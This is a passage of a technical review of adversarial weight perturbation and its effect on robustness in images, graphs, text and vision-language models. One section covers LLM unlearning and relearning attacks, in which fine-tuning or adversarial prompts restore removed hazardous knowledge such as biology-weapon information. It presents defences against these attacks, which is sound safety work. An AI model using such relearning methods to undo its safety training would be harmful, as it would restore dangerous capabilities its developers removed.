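But one-step training can fail suddenly. Within a few hundred batches, robustness to PGD falls almost to zero, while the network remains robust to the FGSM attack used in training. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, becomes more likely as the bound on the input perturbation grows.

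Robust overfitting is separate from catastrophic overfitting. It occurs even with multi-step attacks and reduces robustness only on new images. In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to one attack method rather than to a set of images. It loses its robustness to PGD on the training images as well, so the gap between training and test robustness almost disappears.

### Perturbing the early layers most

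Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for the layers where catastrophic overfitting begins. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a bound of 16/255 and added random noise to one layer's weights at a time. Before the overfitting began, the early layers were less sensitive to this noise than the late ones. As it began, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up by far the most sensitive. The largest singular values of their weights, which measure how much a layer can stretch its input, nearly tripled.

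Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from the collapsed network. Removing the largest 10% of weights in the first five layers cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights made almost no difference, and removing large weights from late layers had less effect. They conclude that a few large weights in the early layers form a "pseudo-robust shortcut", which defeats FGSM without making the network robust. The deletions show that these weights support the false robustness, but they are weaker evidence that the weights caused the collapse, because accuracy under PGD was still only 2.65% after their removal.

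Layer-Aware AWP perturbs layer $l$ of $L$ by a fraction of its norm that shrinks with depth:

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{0.3}\right)$$

With 17 layers, the first layer gets the full fraction $\beta$, the second about 35% of $\beta$, the fifth 16%, and the last 0.6%. S2O and the trace penalty, by contrast, apply their penalties only at the last layer.

The method differs from AWP in two other ways. First, it uses one gradient calculation for both the input attack and the weight shift, so it needs no extra pass. An epoch took 11.8 seconds, compared with 11.0 for FGSM alone and 59.1 for PGD-10. Second, it never removes the shift, so each update starts from the shifted weights and the perturbations accumulate from batch to batch.

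The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, without early stopping. Each column uses the same bound in training and testing:

| Training attack | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 42.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With Layer-Aware AWP | 43.14 | 15.69 | 8.04 |
| FGSM from a larger random start | 44.21 | 18.58 | 0.00 |
| With Layer-Aware AWP | 44.97 | 19.55 | 8.85 |
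| PGD-10 | 46.37 | 21.98 | 10.88 |

Layer-Aware AWP prevented every collapse in these tests. Where plain FGSM training didn't collapse, the method added less than a point. Lin and colleagues used a different $\beta$ for each bound and type of start, from 0.001 to 0.48, so someone with a new setup would have to search for a suitable value.

They also tested which parts of the method matter, at a bound of 16/255:

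| Weight perturbation | Unaltered (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | 88.47 | 0.00 |
| AWP without removing the shift | 30.00 | 12.53 |
| Layer-Aware AWP | 64.83 | 15.69 |
| Layer-Aware AWP in a random direction | 53.87 | 11.22 |

Keeping the shift prevents the collapse. Concentrating it on the early layers adds 3 points of robustness and 35 points of accuracy on unaltered images. This is good evidence from Lin and colleagues that perturbing the late layers is wasteful in this setting. Even random shifts prevent the collapse, although random weight perturbation did almost nothing against robust overfitting in Wu and colleagues' tests.

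Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. After 200 epochs at a bound of 8/255, the better version of Layer-Aware AWP had 37.37% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. After 30 epochs, it had scored 44.97% under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test.

### The collapse as weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes the collapse in terms of the path the weights take rather than by layer. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a bound of 8/255 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

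Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69–77%. Because the training loss is almost flat along this path, its gradient does little to move the weights back toward the averaged ones.

This could explain why AWP failed in Lin and colleagues' test. If the attack used in training is too weak, the training loss can be flat along the direction in weight space that destroys robustness. AWP moves the weights along the gradient of that loss, which has almost no component in a flat direction, and then removes the shift.

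Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on separate validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. A one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed in none of four with this reset, and its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. With so few runs, the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. Pan compares many one-step methods but doesn't include Layer-Aware AWP. Scores from Pan's paper can't be compared with those from Lin and colleagues, because an FGSM version tested in both scored 47.77% in Pan's and 44.21% in theirs.

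The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually collapses too. This is a difficulty for the theory, because the argument for resetting assumes that the drift has no consistent direction. Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training and says that this assumption doesn't hold there.

Lin and colleagues' explanation and Pan's are mostly compatible. If large weights defeat FGSM, the training loss would stay low, so training would not remove them. But the two accounts emphasize different layers. Pan outlines how the weights could drift this way through the last layer, where larger class scores can hide the gradient from short attacks, whereas Lin and colleagues found the greatest change in the first few layers. Replacing one layer at a time with its averaged weights in a collapsed network would test which layers matter more. If restoring the early layers brought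 back most of the robustness, the perturbation should concentrate there, as it does in Layer-Aware AWP.

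## How much does it add when there is extra or generated data?

AWP improves robust accuracy less when the network also trains on extra images. On CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 3 points for TRADES trained on the original photographs alone, but by half a point when the training set also contained 500,000 unlabelled images. Even without AWP, adding a few hundred thousand generated images almost eliminates robust overfitting. These images also improve the best checkpoint far more than AWP does, so they must do more than prevent overfitting.

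### Pre-training and unlabelled images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* includes two tests with extra images, both on a WideResNet-28-10 with $\gamma = 0.005$. The first pre-trains the network on another image collection, then fine-tunes it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The second uses RST, which keeps the extra images in the training set throughout. The closest comparison for RST is TRADES on the original data, although that network is a WideResNet-34-10.

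| Training | AutoAttack, without AWP (%) | AutoAttack, with AWP (%) | Gain, AutoAttack (points) | Gain, PGD-20 (points) | Change on unaltered images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, original data | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 | 2.94 | +0.71 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 2.47 | 4.03 | +0.44 |
| RST, 500,000 extra images | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 | 1.13 | −1.44 |

AWP's gain with RST is 0.52 points, or 52 of the 10,000 test images. That is little more than the standard error of 0.3 to 0.45 points for such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The gains under PGD-20 and SPSA, both about 1.1 points, suggest a small real improvement. But AWP also lowers RST's accuracy on unaltered images by 1.44 points, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 73% of the images.

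The size of the pre-training gain is also uncertain because, as with TRADES, the baseline's scores seem to come from two different networks. RobustBench lists the original pre-trained network with the same AutoAttack score that Wu and colleagues give, 54.92%, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 87.11%, not the 87.89% they give. Still, the gain under SPSA was 3.00 points, which supports a real improvement of roughly this size.

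AWP adds less to RST than to pre-training, which fits the idea that AWP and extra data both reduce overfitting. Fine-tuning after pre-training uses only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the network can still memorize them. RST mixes in ten times as many other images, which makes memorizing harder and leaves less overfitting for AWP to reduce.

### Later recipes without extra data

Several newer methods improve on AWP without extra images. RobustBench lists one of them, *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), or LBGAT, both with and without AWP. LBGAT trains an ordinary network and a robust one together, and pushes the robust network's class scores on attacked images towards the ordinary network's scores on the originals. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, its leaderboard score is 29.33% without AWP and 31.20% with it, a difference of 1.87 points. Accuracy on unaltered images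 is also higher with AWP, at 62.99% compared with 60.64%.

The settings of the two entries don't match exactly. According to a note on RobustBench, the version without AWP uses a bound of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. This difference probably changes accuracy by only roughly 0.4 points, since that network loses 31 points between no attack and the full bound, or about 4 points for each 1/255. Other settings could matter more. RobustBench lists another LBGAT network of the same size, also without AWP, with 27.16% robustness and 70.25% accuracy on unaltered images. The 1.87 points are therefore a plausible but uncontrolled estimate of AWP's contribution.

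These are the AutoAttack scores of other recipes on the same architecture, none of them with extra or generated images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AWP, 2020 entry | 56.17 | 28.86 |
| LAS-AT (learns the attack settings) | 56.26 | 30.77 |
| Low-temperature distillation | 56.94 | 30.59 |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss | 57.09 | 31.91 |
| DAJAT (combines several image augmentations) | 57.81 | 31.85 |

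RobustBench mentions AWP as a component only for LBGAT. The other rows give scores for whole recipes, so we can't tell from them how much AWP contributed. Progress on the original data was slow. The best of these recipes is 1.64 points more robust than the 2020 AWP network on CIFAR-10 and about 3 points more robust on CIFAR-100.

### Generated images and robust overfitting

Generated images brought much larger gains. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) enlarged CIFAR-10 without outside photographs. They generated a million images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The model had been trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then ran TRADES with weight averaging. The robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 against AutoAttack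 combined with one further attack rose from 54.44% to 60.73%.

Even extremely blurry generated images helped. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each class and drew a million samples. Training on batches of 80% real photographs and 20% generated samples raised robustness by 0.93 points.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same recipe but used a newer diffusion model, whose images resemble real ones more closely. A million of these raised the same type of network to 63.35%. They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the amount of training the same. Each of the 400 epochs used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, which gives the average number of times the network saw each generated one:

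| Generated images | Average views of each | AutoAttack, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, last checkpoint (%) | Lost after the best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
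| 50 million | under 1 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

Robust overfitting almost disappears with 200,000 generated images, even though the network sees each of them about 70 times. It sees each real photograph less often than before, about 120 times instead of 400. As the generated set grows, robustness falls on the training images and rises on the test images, the same two changes that AWP produces.

Beyond a million generated images, the gains are small. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited size, but training length is also a limit, because 400 epochs can use at most about 16 million generated images. With 20 million images and larger batches, they extended training from 400 to 2,400 epochs, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, doubling training to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

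The extra images may not be the only reason robust overfitting disappears. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images to plain adversarial training, robustness still swung widely from epoch to epoch. Gowal's and Wang's groups use weight averaging, which evens out such swings. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that weight averaging works better when there is less robust overfitting. If so, generated images and weight averaging make each other more effective.

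### Do AWP and extra data fix the same fault?

With a million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training rises from 45.29% to 63.50%. This gain can be broken down in the same way as AWP's:

$$18.21 = 9.08 + 8.98 + 0.15$$

Extra data prevents a late decline of 9.08 points, improves the best checkpoint by 8.98 points, and adds a small rise of 0.15 points after it. AWP also prevents most of the late decline, so the two methods overlap there. But AWP improves the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 by only about 1 to 3 points, so the rest of the benefit of extra data must come from something else.

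Stutz and colleagues' results support this, because extra unlabelled images gave a lower test error than AWP at the same training error. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that AWP directly prevents the network from fitting low-loss images. Adding many new images has a similar effect, since the network sees each one too rarely to fit it closely. New images also show the network more of the variety within each class, which a weight perturbation can't do.

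If the overlap is large, other remedies for robust overfitting should also lose their value once there are enough generated images. Data augmentation does lose its value. AutoAugment did about as well as AWP in Stutz and colleagues' tests on the original data. But when Wang and colleagues used a million generated images, AutoAugment and four other augmentation methods gave AutoAttack accuracy between 0.05 and 0.54 points lower than simple crops and flips. Label smoothing, however, still added half a point.

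AWP can still help when training uses a million generated images. In trace-penalty experiments with that many, Wang, Ding and colleagues found that AWP added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. But they list AWP and weight averaging as separate alternatives, so AWP could add less to a recipe that already averages its weights.

Even a small gain might be worth the extra computation. On residual networks, AWP lengthens training by 8 to 19%. In the long runs by Wang and colleagues, training 20% longer, from 2,000 to 2,400 epochs, added only 0.09 points. If AWP added even a few tenths of a point there, it would be a better use of the time. Training the same network on 20 million generated images with weight averaging, once with AWP and once without, would test this. The test should also measure training robustness, because the gap between training and test robustness, which AWP is meant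 to narrow, may already be small.

### Data, network size and training length

The best published scores come from combining more images with larger networks and longer training. Each comparison below changes mainly one of these. The first two are from Wu and colleagues, the next four from Wang and colleagues, and the last from Gowal and colleagues.

| Change | Network and data | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
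|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add AWP | WideResNet-34-10, original data | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
| Add AWP | WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 unlabelled images | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 |
| Add 1 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 54.37 | 63.35 | 8.98 |
| Increase them to 50 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35 | 64.53 | 1.18 |
| Train for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | 63.69 | 67.31 | 3.62 |
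| Use a WideResNet-70-16 instead of a 28-10 | 50 million generated images | 67.17 | 70.69 | 3.52 |
| Use a WideResNet-70-16 instead of a ResNet-18 | Original data | 50.64 | 57.14 | 6.50 |

The first million generated images matter most. The gain from a larger network in the sixth row also includes the effect of slightly longer training (2,000 epochs instead of 1,600).

More data can make up for a much smaller network. With 100 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, more than their WideResNet-70-16, which has over 20 times as many weights, reached on the original data. But size still helps, since the larger network reached 66.10% with the same generated images.

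Generated images helped much less on ImageNet, where five million of them raised the robustness of a ResNet-152 by 0.86 points and that of a ResNet-50 by 0.18. AWP also made almost no difference there for the vision transformers of Wang, Ding and colleagues. Both results would make sense if these networks had more trouble fitting the training images than generalizing from them. Changing the network itself helped much more. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) gained 4 to 9 points on ImageNet by adjusting the balance of depth and width, the first layers, and the block design.

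Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to many CIFAR-10 training runs. For a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training images, the test loss is approximately

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the number of images grows, but $E$ remains no matter how large the network and dataset are. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. If AWP only compensates for having too few images, it can reduce only the second term, which is already small when $D$ is very large. AWP could lower the other terms only if it also helped a network make better use of its weights or of imperfect images.

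In the runs behind this formula, the network saw nearly every image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize, but its robustness was still far from perfect. The formula predicts that robustness levels off near 90%. People reached a similar limit in a small test, because AutoAttack changes some of these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

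### The most robust networks in 2026

In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, the 2020 AWP networks scored 56.17% on CIFAR-10 without extra data and 60.04% with RST. The top entry, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images, scored 73.71%. Its greater size doesn't explain all of its 13.67-point lead over RST with AWP, since Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with a WideResNet-28-10, which has the same depth and width as the RST network.

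These advances don't appear to use AWP. Gowal's and Wang's groups include it only among the earlier results they compare with. Bartoldson and colleagues follow Wang's recipe, and the settings they list include TRADES, label smoothing and weight averaging but not AWP. Peng and colleagues, whose modified WideResNet reached 71.07% with 50 million generated images, name five training methods, none of which is AWP. This doesn't show that AWP would fail in these recipes.

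A vision transformer has since passed the leaderboard's top score. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used the 50 million images from Wang and colleagues, and their largest network reached 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs. At 2,000 epochs it had 72.17%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16 trained for equally long on the same images. They averaged the weights and tested the last checkpoint without early stopping. Skipping early stopping would have lowered the score of a network trained on the original data by many points.

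They also varied the share of generated images when training a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only real photographs, 71.29% with an equal mixture, and 73.77% with 90% generated images. With only generated images, it was slightly lower, at 73.56%.

Other researchers add components to networks that are already robust. Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the final layer with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. This raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under attack from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the batch, and small changes can make the network's output jump, so ordinary gradient attacks can fail even when the network isn't robust. Wang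 therefore designed a special set of attacks, so the 76.4% can't be compared directly with leaderboard scores. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of MeanSparse, a similar addition to the same network. RobustBench lists it at 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a better-adapted attack, which is lower than the original network's score.

Diffusion models may also help in ways other than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features as well as the labels.

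## Does the method work on graphs, text and language models?

Perturbing the weights can help in all three settings, but much of the work called AWP leaves out the attack on the inputs. On graphs, plain AWP barely helps, though a modified version raises accuracy by up to 3.4 points. On text, adding AWP changed robustness by −2 to +8 points. In language models, researchers perturb the weights for a different purpose, which is to stop later fine-tuning from undoing safety measures.

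| Field | Are inputs attacked in training? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | No | Accuracy on unaltered and attacked graphs |
| Text classification | Yes, as word embeddings | Resistance to word substitutions |
| Unlearning in language models | No | Resistance to later changes in the weights |
| Vision-language models | Yes | Accuracy on unaltered, unfamiliar and attacked images |
| Brain signals | Yes | Accuracy on unaltered and attacked signals from new people |

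### Graphs: why plain AWP fails

A graph neural network classifies items using both their own features and the links between them. In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. The usual baseline is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which mixes each node's features with its neighbours' in every layer.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yihan Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022) train on unaltered graphs and perturb only the weights, so their method is SAM with AWP's separate limit for each layer. On the citation network Cora, a two-layer GCN reached 84.14% accuracy with ordinary training and 84.23% with AWP at $\gamma = 0.1$. Accuracy fell to 41.19% at $\gamma = 0.5$, and at $\gamma = 1$ it was 29.18% with hardly any variation between runs, probably because the network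 gave every node the same label.

Yihan Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to vanishing gradients. A perturbation of $\gamma$ times a layer's norm can make that norm $1+\gamma$ times as large. With two layers and $\gamma = 2.5$, the class scores could grow about twelvefold. The network would then give one class almost all the probability, and the gradient would be close to zero. A three-layer linear network trained on non-graph data failed in the same way when $\gamma$ rose from 0.2 to 0.25, so the problem isn't specific to graphs.

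This explanation is incomplete, because extreme confidence removes the gradient of the cross-entropy only when the confident answer is right. AWP moves the weights towards wrong answers, where that gradient is large. For $\gamma \ge 1$, there is a simpler explanation. The limit then allows $v_l = -w_l$, which sets a whole layer to zero. In a GCN without bias terms, all $K$ classes then get equal scores, so

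$$\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|} L(w+v) \;\ge\; \ln K$$

whatever the weights are. A network with all its weights at zero reaches exactly $\ln K$, because its perturbation must also be zero. A useless network is therefore an optimal solution of the objective. AWP takes one gradient step instead of finding the exact maximum, so training need not end there. But in a two-class test with large $\gamma$, the loss did stay almost constant and the network's output stayed near zero.

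### Weighted and truncated AWP

The proposed remedy, WT-AWP, makes two changes. It perturbs only the first layer ("truncated"), and it mixes the loss at the perturbed weights with the ordinary loss ("weighted"):

$$\lambda\,L(w+v) + (1-\lambda)\,L(w)$$

Yihan Wu and colleagues tested each change separately on Cora. These are the accuracies on the unaltered graph, averaged over 200 runs, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the weighted versions:

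| Method | $\gamma = 0.1$ (%) | $\gamma = 0.5$ (%) | $\gamma = 1$ (%) | $\gamma = 2.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 84.23 | 41.19 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| Truncated only | 84.23 | 82.45 | 60.29 | 29.51 |
| Weighted only | 84.20 | 84.63 | 84.32 | 83.98 |
| Both | 84.09 | 84.93 | 85.06 | 84.94 |

Weighting matters much more than truncation. This fits the simpler explanation, because perturbing only the first layer can still set that layer to zero, while the ordinary loss is always lower for a network that has learned something. The best setting ($\lambda = 0.7$, $\gamma = 1$) reached 85.16%, about one percentage point above ordinary training. Taking five weight steps instead of one didn't help.

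These values of $\gamma$ are hundreds of times larger than those used for images. The argument for them is a PAC-Bayesian bound whose complexity term shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, but the loss at the perturbed weights also rises. The bound is also vacuous, because its complexity term is about 2,000 with 90,000 weights, 250 labelled nodes and $\gamma = 1$.

WT-AWP raised accuracy on unaltered graphs by 0.2 to 1.1 points across three network types and three datasets. It also improved accuracy in classifying whole graphs by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

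### Attacked graphs

An attacker can add or delete a graph's edges before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion). DICE, PGD and Metattack are methods for choosing the changes. The table shows how many points WT-AWP added to the accuracy of a GCN. The percentages are the attacker's budget for changes. Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

| Graph | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
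| Unaltered | +0.93 | +0.98 | +0.14 |
| Poisoned by PGD, 5% | +1.40 | +1.69 | +0.55 |
| Poisoned by Metattack, 5% | +0.44 | +1.30 | +0.98 |
| Evasion by DICE, 10% | +1.06 | +1.97 | +0.23 |
| Evasion by PGD, 10% | +0.70 | +0.47 | +2.21 |

On the two citation networks, WT-AWP raises accuracy about as much without an attack as under one, so much of the benefit seems to be better accuracy in general, not resistance to attack. On Polblogs, WT-AWP helps more under attack, but a defence designed for graphs helps far more. That defence, which replaces the graph with a simplified, low-rank version, raised accuracy under Metattack from 79.74% to 91.76%, while WT-AWP raised it to 80.72%. Using both gave 92.28%.

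*CAP* (2021) perturbs both the weights and the node features of graph networks, also to reduce overfitting.

### Text: embeddings and weights

An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255, but text has no equally small change, so attackers swap whole words, such as "good" for "great". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) considers an attacker who can replace any combination of words, using a list of allowed substitutes for each. A 20-word sentence with ten options per word has $10^{20}$ versions, and an attacker can't move smoothly from one to another by following a gradient.

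Training usually avoids this problem by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. A perturbed embedding rarely corresponds to a real word, so the training attack only roughly approximates the attack used in testing. The weights are ordinary numbers, so a trainer can perturb them just as in an image classifier.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, perturbed both the embeddings and the weights of BERT, a text encoder. In their preliminary experiments, existing weight-perturbation methods gave poor robustness. They found that perturbing the weights worked better when they also perturbed the embeddings. They added AWP to two embedding attacks, PGD and FreeLB. FreeLB trains on the average gradient over all the steps of the attack. Their datasets were SST-2 and IMDB, which contain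 film reviews, and AGNEWS, which contains news articles.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger attacks. The attacks follow limits from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences, to keep the altered texts reasonable.

| Training | SST-2 (%) | AGNEWS (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| PGD on embeddings | 27.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
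| PGD with AWP | 26.5 | 48.0 | 41.3 |
| FreeLB++ (stronger FreeLB) | 31.8 | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| FreeLB with AWP | 33.7 | 51.7 | 43.9 |
| MAWP | 37.8 | 51.4 | 52.6 |

AWP's effect is inconsistent. Added to PGD, it raises the score by 7.9 points on IMDB but lowers it slightly on the other datasets. Added to FreeLB, it raises scores by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Each score comes from 1,000 texts and three training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The perturbation may also have been too weak. Xu and colleagues took ten steps, each 0.00001 of the weights' norm, so the total perturbation is at most about 0.0001 of the norm, a tenth of the smallest limit recommended for images.

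The paper's own method, MAWP, is clearly better than the others on the two film-review datasets. It adds up the weight perturbations from all the steps and subtracts the total from the original weights. Since the perturbations point in the direction that increases the loss, subtracting them acts as an extra descent step. Part of MAWP's advantage may therefore come from faster training rather than a flatter loss. MAWP still beat the other methods without carrying the accumulated perturbation from one batch to the next, but that version needed more epochs.

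The results of one text experiment resembled robust overfitting in images. On SST-2, robustness to TextFooler clearly declined late in a 40-epoch run with FreeLB++, but with FreeLB and AWP it was still improving after 35 epochs.

Some practitioners also use AWP to improve the ordinary accuracy of fine-tuned encoders such as DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The closest controlled evidence comes from the same BERT experiments, in which adding AWP changed accuracy on unaltered text by between −0.9 and +0.5 points. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments also perturbed the embeddings, but it gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

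### Language models: resisting changes to the weights

Developers sometimes want a language model to lose knowledge it has learned, such as information useful for making biological weapons. Unlearning methods train the model to stop revealing it, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can often restore the knowledge with a few dozen examples. Researchers call this a relearning attack.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, prepare the model for this with SAM. They don't attack the inputs. Their objective is

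$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le r} \; \ell_{\text{forget}}(w+v) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

The forget loss $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ is low when it keeps its other abilities. Moving the weights to raise the forget loss restores the unwanted knowledge. The perturbation $v$ therefore simulates fine-tuning the model, and the trainer looks for weights where a small change doesn't undo the unlearning.

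Weight perturbation serves a different purpose in unlearning than in AWP for images. In unlearning, the attacker changes the model's weights, so perturbing them during training simulates the attack, as PGD does for input attacks in adversarial training. The method is judged by how much of the removed knowledge returns after the attack. In AWP for images, the weight perturbation is only a means of improving robust accuracy on new images.

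A loss that is flat within a small radius does not guarantee protection against an attacker who fine-tunes for long enough to move the weights outside it. Training perturbs the weights by a single gradient step of length 0.01, whereas a relearning attack can take many steps and use any data the attacker chooses. Fan and colleagues found that a radius of 0.001 gave little protection, while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

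They tested the method on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with seven billion weights, using the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Their baseline, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to avoid the answers in the forget set. The score is the share of questions the model gets wrong, so a higher score means better unlearning. Guessing randomly among the four answers would score about 0.75.

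| Training | Before relearning | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With random weight perturbation | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

SAM gives the best protection in every column. Random weight perturbation also helps, unlike in Wu, Xia and Wang's image experiments. Against longer fine-tuning, though, SAM's worst-case step is much better, at 0.59 compared with 0.42. SAM lowers accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44% to 42%. It also only delays relearning, since most of the unwanted knowledge returns after fine-tuning on 60 examples.

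SAM also made two other unlearning methods more resistant. One of them, RMU, remained less resistant than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU changes only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them. SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, such as news articles or mathematics problems.

The weight perturbation also helped against attacks on the inputs. Adversarial prompts recovered much of the knowledge from the plain NPO model but none from the versions trained with SAM or random weight perturbation. The plain model still predicted the first few words of an answer almost as the original model did, while the other versions had unlearned those words too.

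In related work, *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to remove hallucinations from models that handle both images and text, so that the hallucinations don't return after relearning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. It combines perturbed embeddings with a method that weakens the effect of harmful gradients on the weights, and the company applies both before it sees any customer data.

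*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that safety training can fail even without an attacker, under random weight noise or quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. To address this, it adds a second training stage for the layers that matter most for robustness. This stage uses zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights using only loss values, without computing gradients.

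### Vision-language models

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Ordinary fine-tuning leaves it defenceless against PGD attacks, while adversarial fine-tuning makes it much less accurate on unaltered images. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off in *The Geometry of Robustness* with GRACE, a method that adversarially perturbs both the images and the weights.

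GRACE uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix (one with few independent directions) for each layer. The weight perturbation is another low-rank matrix, with a higher rank in layers where the loss curves more sharply. A further penalty keeps an image's features similar whether the image is unaltered, attacked, or processed with perturbed weights.

On ImageNet with a bound of 4/255, GRACE was much more accurate than the best earlier method, PMG-AFT, on unaltered images (74.21% versus 58.20%), but slightly less accurate under one of AutoAttack's four attacks (25.44% versus 26.80%).

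The ablations use a combined robustness score, which averages accuracy under attack on three groups of datasets with accuracy on naturally difficult photographs. Because the photographs are unaltered, a model with no resistance to attack can still score about 8 or 9.

| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Unaltered ImageNet (%) | Combined robustness score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 | 8.2 |
| Attacked images only (TeCoA) | 60.0 | 22.5 |
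| Attacked images and weights, no adaptive ranks | 71.0 | 17.2 |
| Attacked images and weights, adaptive ranks | 72.5 | 22.2 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 22.4 |

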